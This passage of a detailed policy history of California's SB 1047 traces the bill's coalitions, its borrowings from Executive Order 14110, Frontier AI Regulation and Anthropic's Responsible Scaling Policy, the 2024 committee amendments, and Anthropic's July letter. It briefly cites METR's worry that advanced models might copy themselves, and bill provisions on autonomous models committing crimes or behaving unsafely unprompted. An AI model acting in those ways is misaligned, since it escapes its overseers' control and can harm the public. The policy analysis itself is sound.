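Still, the partners gave up more than the Action Fund did. The bill's definition of critical harm never covered biased algorithms, Encode's original cause. Economic Security California Action lost the pricing rule and ended up with an unfunded plan. It kept supporting the bill, but Olle's argument changed. In a May statement, she was still promoting CalCompute as a way to "truly embrace innovation and competition" (Economic Security California Action, 2024). By late August, she was asking Newsom to sign the bill so that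 a few rich executives could not decide what was safe for everyone else. She was now presenting the safety rules themselves as a check on corporate power, which is a reasonable view for an anti-monopoly group.

Ball objected to the AI safety movement's allies. After the veto, in a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten, he pointed to the more than 100 members of an actors' union whom Encode had recruited late in the campaign. He wrote that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and supported the bill because they disliked AI. He feared that a movement of people who generally welcomed technology would become one more left-wing cause, in an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He wanted its members to split SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and look for agreement on those.

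Alexander partly agreed. He thought the actors' union would back almost any bill against AI, however distant from its own concerns. But he replied that allies do not have to agree about everything, and gave the example of the Western powers fighting the Nazis alongside socialists they distrusted. He also doubted that compromise would win over the industry, writing that supporters had already weakened SB 1047 a good deal and the big companies had ignored the concessions. He thought Ball had to show that any opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker version.

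In 2026, Qureshi asked Revanur whether broad coalitions end up pursuing only what everyone can agree on. She called it a fair concern and said Encode dealt with it by deciding in advance what it would not support, and by building enough trust that partners would listen when it refused. As an example, she said Encode's general counsel checks child-safety bills for threats to free speech before the group backs them.

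That is a good answer to the fear that partners will rewrite a bill, and the partners did not rewrite the core of SB 1047. It does less to answer Ball, who complained about people supporting the text for reasons unrelated to it. Legislators still count such supporters, and most large coalitions have some. The safety groups risked that opponents could cite the actors as evidence that the bill was simply anti-AI, which CAIS and Wiener had spent months denying.

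## Which earlier proposals did the text draw on?

CalCompute and the pricing rule grew out of arguments about competition. The safety provisions came mostly from documents that governments, researchers and AI companies published in 2023. Some passages of SB 1047 copy an earlier text almost word for word, while others only resemble one. The shutdown requirement has no clear source.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted the voluntary commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). That month *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described how governments could regulate the most capable models. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but nobody from CAIS. In early September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican,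 proposed a framework for a federal law (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, copy in the AGORA legal database).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a set of rules the company wrote for itself, took effect on 19 September. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the Federal Register published the official text as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

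These documents were the source of most of the safety provisions in the bill Wiener introduced in February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

| Provision as introduced | Likely source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110; Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the number earlier | Shared wording |
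| Coverage of models that perform as well with less computing | Anderljung and colleagues | Resemblance only |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Wiener's 2023 outline for the idea, the executive order for the details | Shared wording |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | White House commitments | Stated by Wiener's office, in general terms |
| Security of model weights | White House commitments | Stated by Wiener's office, in general terms |
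| Written safety and security protocol | Anthropic's policy | Shared wording, but only short phrases |
| Safety determination before training | Anderljung and colleagues | Resemblance only |
| Full shutdown | Unclear | None |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Anderljung and colleagues for the idea, data-breach law for the details | Resemblance for the idea, shared wording for the details |
| Frontier Model Division | Blumenthal–Hawley framework; Anderljung and colleagues | Resemblance only |

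### What came from the executive order

The copying is clearest in the passages about computing power. Biden's order required companies to report on any model whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, and the same phrase appears in the bill's definition of a covered model. Both texts define a computing cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected by data center networking", with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

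The drafters made a small error in copying the order, which refers to connections of over 100 gigabits per second. The bill had only "over 100 gigabits", which is an amount of data, not a speed. The March version restored "per second". The bill also left out the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so it also covered clusters spread over several sites.

The bill also took from the order its list of facts that cloud companies had to collect about their customers. In both texts the list includes the source of payment, down to any "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier", as well as email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses a customer used. Biden's list applied to foreigners who rented American computing through foreign resellers. It built on an order aimed at foreign hackers that Trump issued in January 2021, on the last full day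 of his first term. The bill applied the list to any customer, American or foreign, who used enough computing to train a covered model. Wiener had already included identity checks on customers in his September outline, before Biden's order.

The order required developers only to tell the federal government about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. A company with poor protection could have complied by describing it accurately, whereas the bill would have required developers to protect the weights.

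In the order, the threshold was a stopgap that applied until the Secretary of Commerce had worked out better technical criteria, but the bill wrote it into statute. The order also had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The drafters left that one out, which is surprising because the first item on the bill's list of harms included biological weapons.

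Supporters openly linked the bill to Biden's executive order on AI. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, his office quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, who said that it "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off". In the same announcement, the office called the order's future doubtful. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the bill repeated the order's threshold instead of referring to the order, so the threshold would have survived if Newsom had signed the bill. Other parts of the introduced text were more vulnerable to the revocation because they required developers to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that the order had told to write some guidance.

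### Why 10^26?

The order doesn't explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed the same figure in July. They wanted a test that a company could apply before training, but nobody had a reliable way to predict what a planned model would be able to do. The amount of computing could serve as a rough substitute because developers plan it in advance, regulators can measure it objectively, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It also gives some indication of whether a company can afford to comply, since 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $100 million or more at the time. The paper presented the threshold as one option and did not firmly recommend it.

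Wiener made a similar case to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, but that its performance on any single task is harder to predict. A developer could therefore be fairly sure that its next model would be better overall without knowing whether it would be better at, say, designing a pathogen. Tests of the largest models so far, which had used about 10^25 operations, had found "warning signs" but no hazardous capabilities. A model trained with ten times as many operations was therefore worth testing before release.

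CAIS used the same phrase, "warning signs", in its letter to the committee. The letter quoted METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR thought that systems more capable than GPT-4 needed careful checks, because it was no longer obvious that they couldn't copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. The overlap suggests that CAIS supplied some of Wiener's technical argument, as sponsors normally do, but it does not show that the number came from CAIS. The bill already contained the number when CAIS wrote the letter, and by Ball's account CAIS had wanted strict rules to start at 10^23.

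A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. The coalition also objected that size was a poor guide to risk, since a small model could be more dangerous than a large one.

Anderljung and colleagues had already noticed that a fixed computing threshold lets increasingly capable models go unregulated, because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. They suggested lowering the threshold over time according to how well new models did on standard tests, or benchmarks. The bill took a simpler approach and also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to do about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same performance, a model trained with 2.5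 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would have been covered. Another clause covered models that did badly on one benchmark but were otherwise just as capable.

The clause made the threshold last longer but also made it vaguer. The Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks were common, and Wiener promised to clarify the definition. The clause also did not address the coalition's second objection, because small models with one dangerous speciality would have stayed outside the bill. The biological threshold in Biden's order would have covered at least some of them.

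The European Union's AI Act set the threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models at 10^25 operations of training compute. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), this was reportedly a compromise between sides that wanted 10^24 and 10^26. Nobody had found a point at which models become dangerous. If Wiener's estimate of existing models was right, the European threshold was close to the compute used to train the largest of them, and California's was well above it.

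### Protocols, incident reports and a state office

The safety and security protocol probably drew most on Anthropic's work. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its own policy a series of "technical and organizational protocols" and said a protocol of this kind was key to "managing the risks of developing" more capable systems. The bill defined the safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols" that a developer uses "to manage the risks of developing and operating covered models". Either phrase alone could be a coincidence, and European data-protection law has long used a similar expression, technical and organisational measures, but coincidence is less likely when both phrases appear in one definition.

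But the bill set a much lower bar for harm. Anthropic's policy concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model. Two of the bill's categories of harm began at $500 million in damage, and the bill required only that the harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model.

The companies had promised the White House that they would store unreleased model weights securely, limit access to staff who needed it, and watch for insider threats. The bill called for protection suited to the risk, including against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The bill's definition of that term closely follows one that NIST had published years earlier for general computer security.

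The bill's incident-reporting rule had several sources. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that companies might have to report accidents above a certain severity. The White House commitments mention sharing information about dangerous capabilities but set no deadline. The bill's deadline came from older law. Developers had to report "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", the wording of California's law on data breaches, and within 72 hours, which is also the European Union's limit for reporting a breach to regulators. The kinds of incidents covered were new, and included thefts, failed controls, and a model behaving unsafely for a sustained period when no user had asked it to.

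Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which was already on the market. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), their plan would also have let private individuals sue. SB 1047's Frontier Model Division would have been weaker. It would have collected developers' certificates, issued guidance, accredited outside checkers and charged fees to cover its costs, but it could not have refused anyone permission to train or release a model. The Attorney General would have handled enforcement.

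That is closer to the milder options in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which said licences were justified only for the most dangerous AI work and might be excessive for the models of 2023. But the paper also described a supervisory authority that could fine companies itself, which the division could not do.

The division would have had the unusual task of drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. In drafting them, it would have had to take into account much the same factors as the final bill's test of reasonable care.

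The shutdown requirement is harder to trace to an earlier proposal. The White House commitments contain nothing like it, and the executive order did not require it of developers. The closest match is Anthropic's promise to pause the development of larger models if its safety measures fell behind, but a company could keep that promise without being able to switch off a model already in use.

### The "positive safety determination"

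The most unusual part of the introduced bill applied before a model existed. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the finished model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause one of the bill's critical harms, even if that ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

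Developers with less ambitious projects could avoid most of the other duties, including the protocol and the shutdown capability, by making a positive determination. They could do this if their model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that had already received a positive determination. They had to certify their reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, and they still had to report safety incidents.

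A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but only after putting the protocol, the security measures and the shutdown capability in place. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

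Suppose a company planned a model with ten times the computing power of any earlier one. It would expect the model to beat existing models on most benchmarks, so it could not use the shortcut. With no finished model to test, it could hardly rule out hazardous capabilities before training. It would adopt the safeguards, train the model and test it. If the tests were reassuring, it could certify the model and drop most of the safeguards. The next company to train a slightly weaker model could then use the first one as its comparison.

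The trade associations called this a catch-22. They argued that a developer had to test a model to show that it was safe, but could not train a model to test until it had shown that it was safe. The Judiciary Committee answered that the associations had misread the bill, which required developers to "determine whether" they could make a positive determination. Developers could answer "no", and the committee expected most of them to do so. The committee was right about the text, but developers who answered "no" still faced the ban on starting with an unreasonable risk, and they would have had to judge that risk with the same lack of evidence.

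Anderljung and colleagues had considered much the same exemption for models weaker than one known to be safe, but they had doubts about it. A new model might be worse than an old one in most respects but more dangerous because it used a better algorithm or better data. Any difference between the models might matter, and a regulator would need sensitive technical information to tell which ones did. The bill reduced this risk by requiring the new model to score lower on every relevant benchmark, but only for abilities that the benchmarks measured.

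The bill had some protection against careless certificates. A developer could not rely on a determination that overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it by the time of release. Companies would therefore have needed to keep up with their competitors' safety research. (By April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) authorised developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to consider it, and in June a committee of the California Assembly proposed removing the exemption altogether.)

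### Did the bill only codify industry practice?

Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the duties in SB 1047 were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". The trade associations replied that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date" in companies' own promises, federal guidance or foreign law.

Wiener had good evidence on testing and security. The committee pointed out that the companies the bill would regulate had promised the White House similar safeguards. It also quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had told the US Senate in May 2023 that developers of the most powerful models should have to test them internally and externally before release. OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

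But all of this happened after the main training was over. The White House commitments promised tests for "all major public releases" of new models more powerful than any then available, and set no conditions for starting to train one. They also did not specify what a company should do after a bad result. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies had not explained how their tests would affect decisions about release, or how they would decide whether to let the public download a model. The bill, by contrast, barred a developer from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained.

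Anthropic had gone further than the White House list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. So a leading developer had set a precedent for restrictions on training, as Wiener said. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023. Still, the practice of one or two companies is weak evidence of an industry standard. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at leading AI companies, had described risk assessments before training as "nascent" only seven months before Wiener introduced the bill.

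A company can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic has done so several times, and version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in April of that year. Under SB 1047, a developer could also have changed its protocol, but the new version would still have had to meet the bill's requirements, and the developer would have had to send it to the state within ten business days.

The introduced bill would also have turned voluntary practice into law by requiring developers to follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and safety standards generally recognised by experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector". If enough companies adopted a precaution, it might therefore have become mandatory for their competitors. Non-profit groups would also have had some influence over the standards, and CAIS was one of the most prominent in the field. Wiener said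 he had left the definition open on purpose because the field was changing too quickly for a fixed list.

The trade associations answered that nobody knew what would count, and that California should wait for the federal government's new AI Safety Institute to finish its work. They had a point, because Wiener's office had said the bill would help write the best practices of the institute's consortium into law, but the consortium was launched on the same day as the bill and had not yet produced any. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, made a similar complaint in a letter to lawmakers, writing that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". The European Audiovisual Observatory reproduced part of the letter.

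The associations were less convincing when they explained the bill's reach by saying that it also covered any fine-tuning by customers further down the line. The determination, the protocol and the shutdown requirement applied only to models that were "not a derivative model", and a fine-tuned copy was a derivative. The definition of a developer also excluded businesses that only built applications on someone else's model. A few duties, such as incident reporting, had no explicit exception for derivatives, so the associations could reasonably have asked for clearer wording, but their description of the bill as a whole was misleading.

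The comparison with foreign law is closer than they suggested. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act a few weeks before the committee's hearing. The Act's threshold of 10^25 was lower than SB 1047's. It required developers above that threshold to register with the European Commission and meet many safety and security criteria, and it banned some uses of AI. That made it much broader than SB 1047. The Californian bill was arguably tougher on the largest models, since it required a formal judgement before training and backed some certificates with the threat of a perjury charge. Chun and colleagues called it "arguably the strictest AI regulation".

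The associations were closer to the truth about the introduced bill than Wiener was. He was right that leading companies already tested their models and protected their weights, and that a couple had written down their safety policies. But none had agreed to make sworn statements to a state office, follow whatever guidance experts came to accept, or let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable. They had, however, agreed that their voluntary commitments were temporary. The White House text described the commitments as a first step towards "binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

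## What did the committees change before August 2024?

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists 12 versions of SB 1047, including eight sets of amendments between 20 March and 3 July. The Senate's committees made fairly few changes. In June, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee made the largest rewrite, and its staff published a marked-up copy of the main provisions with their reasons for the changes.

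It is often unclear who asked for a change. "Not recorded" in the table means that no document shows who proposed the new wording, though somebody may have complained about the old wording.

| Change | In the text by | Who asked for it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New definition of AI | April | Senate Judiciary Committee, with Wiener and others | Neutral |
| "Positive safety determination" renamed and made optional | 16 April | Not recorded; business groups had complained | Looser |
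| Standards recognised by academic and non-profit experts no longer binding | 16 April | Not recorded; business groups had complained | Looser |
| $100 million cost test added, performance test dropped | 5 June | Not recorded | Looser |
| Shutdown duty narrowed | 5 June, again on 20 June | Open-source developers and business groups | Looser |
| Limited duty exemption abolished | 20 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | Tighter |
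| Ban on starting risky training removed | 20 June | Not recorded | Looser |
| Fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 June | Not recorded | Mixed |
| Loopholes for copies and cluster owners closed | 20 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | Tighter |
| Board of Frontier Models and adjustable thresholds | 20 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | Mostly tighter |
| Wider whistleblower protection | 3 July | Assembly Privacy and Judiciary Committees | Tighter |

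### The Senate's changes

The California Senate Judiciary Committee first changed the definition of "artificial intelligence". Dozens of AI bills were before the legislature that spring, and the committee wanted them all to use one definition, as earlier bills had done for "social media platform". With Wiener and others, it combined wording from NIST, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The new wording defined AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The change had almost no effect on who had to comply with SB 1047, because that depended on computing power.

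In April, Wiener agreed to remove the stray words "in 2024" from the main computing threshold. A lawyer could have argued that they limited the bill to models trained that year.

The California Legislature published a version on 16 April that made several concessions. Developers would no longer have to follow standards recognised by experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector", or those of standard-setting organisations in general. They would still have to follow guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, and the relevant practices of companies with comparable models. The change removed a clause that might have given CAIS's own recommendations legal force.

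The same amendments let the Attorney General decide whether to sue, where the earlier text had said he "shall" do so. They also deleted a general rule that made defendants jointly liable for penalties, keeping it only for companies that had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee approved the bill 11–0 a week later, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page that collects the bill's texts and analyses.

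### The $100 million test

By 5 June, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. It no longer covered a model just because it performed as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

No one is on record asking for the cost test. Encode had told the Senate in the spring that models of this size would cost at least $100 million, and Wiener had said something similar to reassure start-ups. The amendment wrote that estimate into the bill, guaranteeing that cheaper models would not be covered. It also addressed the complaint that the performance test was vague, but only by giving up the bill's coverage of similarly capable models that were trained more efficiently.

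The Assembly Privacy Committee restored some of that protection in June by allowing the Frontier Model Division to change the computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. The committee's staff wanted the division to be able to lower or raise them. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, or models of 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, in which case testing them all would overwhelm the division. But the staff acknowledged that if dangerous models came to cost less than $100 million, the legislature might have to pass another law.

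### Certifying a model before it existed

Business groups had complained of a catch-22 in which developers could not certify a model without training it or train it without certifying it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had replied that developers only had to determine whether they could certify a model. The day after the April hearing, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, still reported that the bill would require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training".

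The 16 April amendments ruled out that reading. They changed "shall" to "may", so a developer could ignore the question and adopt the safeguards. The new name, "limited duty exemption", was also more accurate, since the certificate mainly released a developer from most of its duties.

An amendment on 5 June made the standard easier to meet. Before then, developers had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. The amended bill required "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one, and it specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

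In its next letter, to the Assembly Privacy Committee, the chamber repeated its April argument almost word for word, adding the phrase "reasonable assurance." By then the argument was wrong, because no developer needed the exemption to start training. The chamber still had a point about the exemption's usefulness, since developers of the most capable models could hardly have claimed it before training.

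The Assembly staff were more sympathetic than their Senate colleagues. They called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists", and quoted the chamber's letter to explain the problem. But their solution was to abolish the exemption, which the chamber probably did not want. They also reasoned that since the bill treated all models above the threshold as risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them. Every developer of a covered model would now need a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and a risk assessment, even if its tests found nothing.

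But the marked-up text also deleted the ban on starting to train a model when an unreasonable risk remained. The staff did not discuss this in their explanation of the amendments, although the deletion addressed the chamber's objection more than any earlier change had. A developer now had to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks before training, and the outright ban applied only to using or releasing the finished model, which could be tested.

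The bill still required one forecast before training: a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. This forecast concerned the company's precautions more than the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.

### Shutting down copies that developers no longer held

Open-source developers, who publish their model weights, feared that the bill would make them responsible for switching off every copy that other people had downloaded.

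The April wording gave them good reason. The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill counted any individual, company or group as a person, so the definition covered almost every computer. The drafters may have meant only the developer when they wrote "a person".

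A developer cannot shut down a copy of its model on someone else's computer unless it has built remote control into the model, and a skilled user could probably remove that control. Read literally, then, the bill would have allowed a developer to publish a covered model only if the model qualified for the limited duty exemption, which lifted the shutdown duty.

The 5 June version replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This wording seems to refer indirectly to open-source licences, which anyone can accept on standard terms. The chamber called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and said they did not go far enough.

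The Assembly Privacy Committee removed the licence language. Its much shorter definition of a full shutdown covered the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, the developer's duty to be able to shut down a copy ended once that copy left its control. The staff added that a company could build the shutdown into the hardware it used to train or run the model, without altering the model. They wrote that "the open source community can rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

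They were right about the kill switch, but the chamber had also argued that liability should fall on the person who intended the harm, not on a developer who could neither foresee nor prevent it. The June text did not limit liability this way. It barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could "cause or enable" a critical harm. A company that publishes a model's weights would have had to be confident about the risk on the day of release, because it cannot watch for misuse or withdraw the model afterward, as a company that sells access through its own website can.

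### Who answers for a modified model?

Amendments to the bill limited an open-source developer's responsibility for copies of its model that others modified. In April, a modified copy counted as a derivative of the original model no matter how much further training it received. By 5 June, it no longer counted as one if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing became the developer of a new covered model.

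The two rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For a larger original, responsibility passed to the fine-tuner sooner under the new fixed threshold. If the original had used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, the percentage rule required 10^26 FLOP of fine-tuning and the new rule less than a third of that. The new rule was also easier to apply. Under the old one, a fine-tuner had to know how much computing the original had used, and the bill had required developers to provide that information.

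The committee's staff doubted that the new threshold was low enough. It left the original developer responsible for a model even after someone else had trained it further with nearly a third of the computing needed for the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote. They cited a leaked, possibly unreliable estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They compared this with OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which they put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the estimated original training data.

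The comparison probably overstates the problem, because a change in behaviour is not necessarily a dangerous new ability. Still, it shows that someone could change a model a great deal and stay far below the threshold. The committee kept the number and gave the Frontier Model Division the power to revise it. Oddly, staff were criticising a figure that first appears in their own committee's amendments. Wiener or the sponsors may have supplied it, but the analysis does not give its source.

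### What the Assembly's staff corrected

Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, who prepared the June analysis for the Assembly Privacy Committee, also found mistakes that had got through the Senate.

The worst flaw was a loophole for copies. The bill exempted derivative models from most of its rules, and it defined derivatives to include unmodified copies, no matter who held them. A company could therefore have trained a covered model, copied it to other machines and run the copy without following those rules. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives" throughout the bill.

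The definition of a developer had a similar flaw. It excluded computing clusters and several other kinds of business to protect companies that merely supplied tools or machines. Staff asked what would happen if OpenAI bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. OpenAI might have claimed the exclusion. The new definition covered whoever did the initial training or a large enough amount of fine-tuning.

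Staff also objected to the wording of a requirement that developers "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Sharp and Tosney cited a dictionary that defines "refrain" as holding oneself back, especially from a passing impulse, and suggested that a developer might only have to try its best. This reading seems strained, because the bill said a developer "shall" refrain, and the Senate's staff had read that as a prohibition. But the replacement, that a developer "shall not" release such a model, was less ambiguous.

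Staff had a more substantial objection to the definition of critical harm, which counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. In their example, the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill by pointing out that a person could have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information.

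Staff thought their own solution was flawed. It might give AI companies something like the legal protection that websites have for material their users post, and the public information might itself have come from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

The committee also rewrote the list of harms. Cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models now counted if they caused mass casualties, even without $500 million of damage. The Future of Life Institute had criticised the bill's reliance on that figure in April. But an autonomous model's crime now had to be a serious or violent felony, whereas in April any breach of California's Penal Code was enough.

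### The Board of Frontier Models

The power to change the thresholds let the Frontier Model Division decide which companies had to comply. The committee did not want to leave that decision to an office inside the Department of Technology, so it moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and put a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of it.

The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to the Senate's approval. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one more. The staff hoped this mix would keep the division fair. It reserved two seats for the bill's critics and none for AI safety groups or consumer organisations, though either legislative appointee could have come from such a group. The agency later estimated that the board and division would cost $5 million to $10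 million a year, according to an official analysis reproduced by CalMatters.

If the division had not issued new thresholds by January 2027, the old ones would have stayed in force. The bill would therefore still have defined a covered model even if the board had been slow or divided.

### The July amendments

Wiener had agreed in June to revise enforcement and whistleblower protection with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The 3 July version allowed workers to report concerns to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General, and extended the rules to a developer's contractors and subcontractors. It also protected workers who believed a covered model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had no evidence that the developer had broken the rules. (The audit requirement that the Privacy Committee had added changed too: companies would hire an independent auditor each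 year, without a state system for accrediting them.)

The Judiciary Committee's analysis, also on the CalMatters page, lists many requested changes missing from the bill that reached Newsom. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted to cut everything from the bill except CalCompute. Like Oakland Privacy and the American Economic Liberties Project, it also wanted private individuals to be able to sue. Health-care companies asked for an exemption from the shutdown duty because their systems help to diagnose and monitor patients, and research institutions wanted one too. BSA, a software trade association, preferred rules for dangerous uses of AI. The final bill did, however, require developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

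### How much control did the sponsors keep?

The sponsors kept the bill's basic design. In July it still used computing power to identify the most advanced models, required a written protocol and a shutdown capability, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. No committee tried to replace this design with the rules for particular uses that opponents wanted. The Privacy Committee's staff called the risk assessments and release ban "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

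The sponsors had much less control over how the design worked. A committee removed the exemption, the bill's most unusual feature, after the bill had passed the Senate 32–1. When Sharp and Tosney explained their amendments, they mentioned the sponsors only once, to report what the sponsors had meant by the definition of critical harm. They changed the definition because its wording did not match that intention.

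The mistakes also make it hard to believe that a lobbying group was quietly running the process. CAIS knew a great deal about AI, but the draft still let a company escape most of its duties by copying a file, a problem that Legislative Counsel and three Senate committees also missed. The sponsors may have suggested some of the June amendments in private, and they had little reason to oppose those that made the bill stricter, but unlike the committee, they could not insist on changes.

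The June amendments removed the ban on risky training, but they also closed loopholes and abolished an exemption. They are therefore poorly described by the official floor analysis from late August, when the bill returned to the Senate, which described the Assembly's amendments as having "drastically" narrowed what developers had to do.

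## What did industry pressure change in August 2024?

Most of the changes that narrowed the bill came in mid-August, after Anthropic had told the Assembly its terms for supporting it. The company did this in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, with a copy to Wiener (Anthropic, 2024). Wicks chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee that could demand changes before the full Assembly voted. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made every change on its list, but said it "may or may not" support it if the legislature made only some of them.

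### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core". It thought companies training the most expensive models should have a written plan for preventing catastrophes, tell the public honestly how the plan works, and have an incentive to make it effective. It had used its own plan for two product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford a $100 million model. This part of the bill would have required little extra work from Anthropic, since it already had such a plan.

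Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July text, the state could seek large fines from a developer whose safety and security protocol was not good enough. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like, and that state officials with no experience of building AI models might be wrong about what works. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a protocol and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

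Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to write and publish a protocol, but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company had no protocol, broke the one it had or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the attack. A developer, however, can train an AI model to refuse to help.

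Anthropic thought this approach should also appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could ignore the risk "at their own peril". The proposal is weak here because most of the people in peril would be members of the public. Deterrence also works badly on a company that could not afford to pay for a catastrophe.

The rest of the letter asked for more specific changes. The table compares the bill's July text with its final text and shows which of these requests the California Legislature met.

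| Anthropic's request | July text | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
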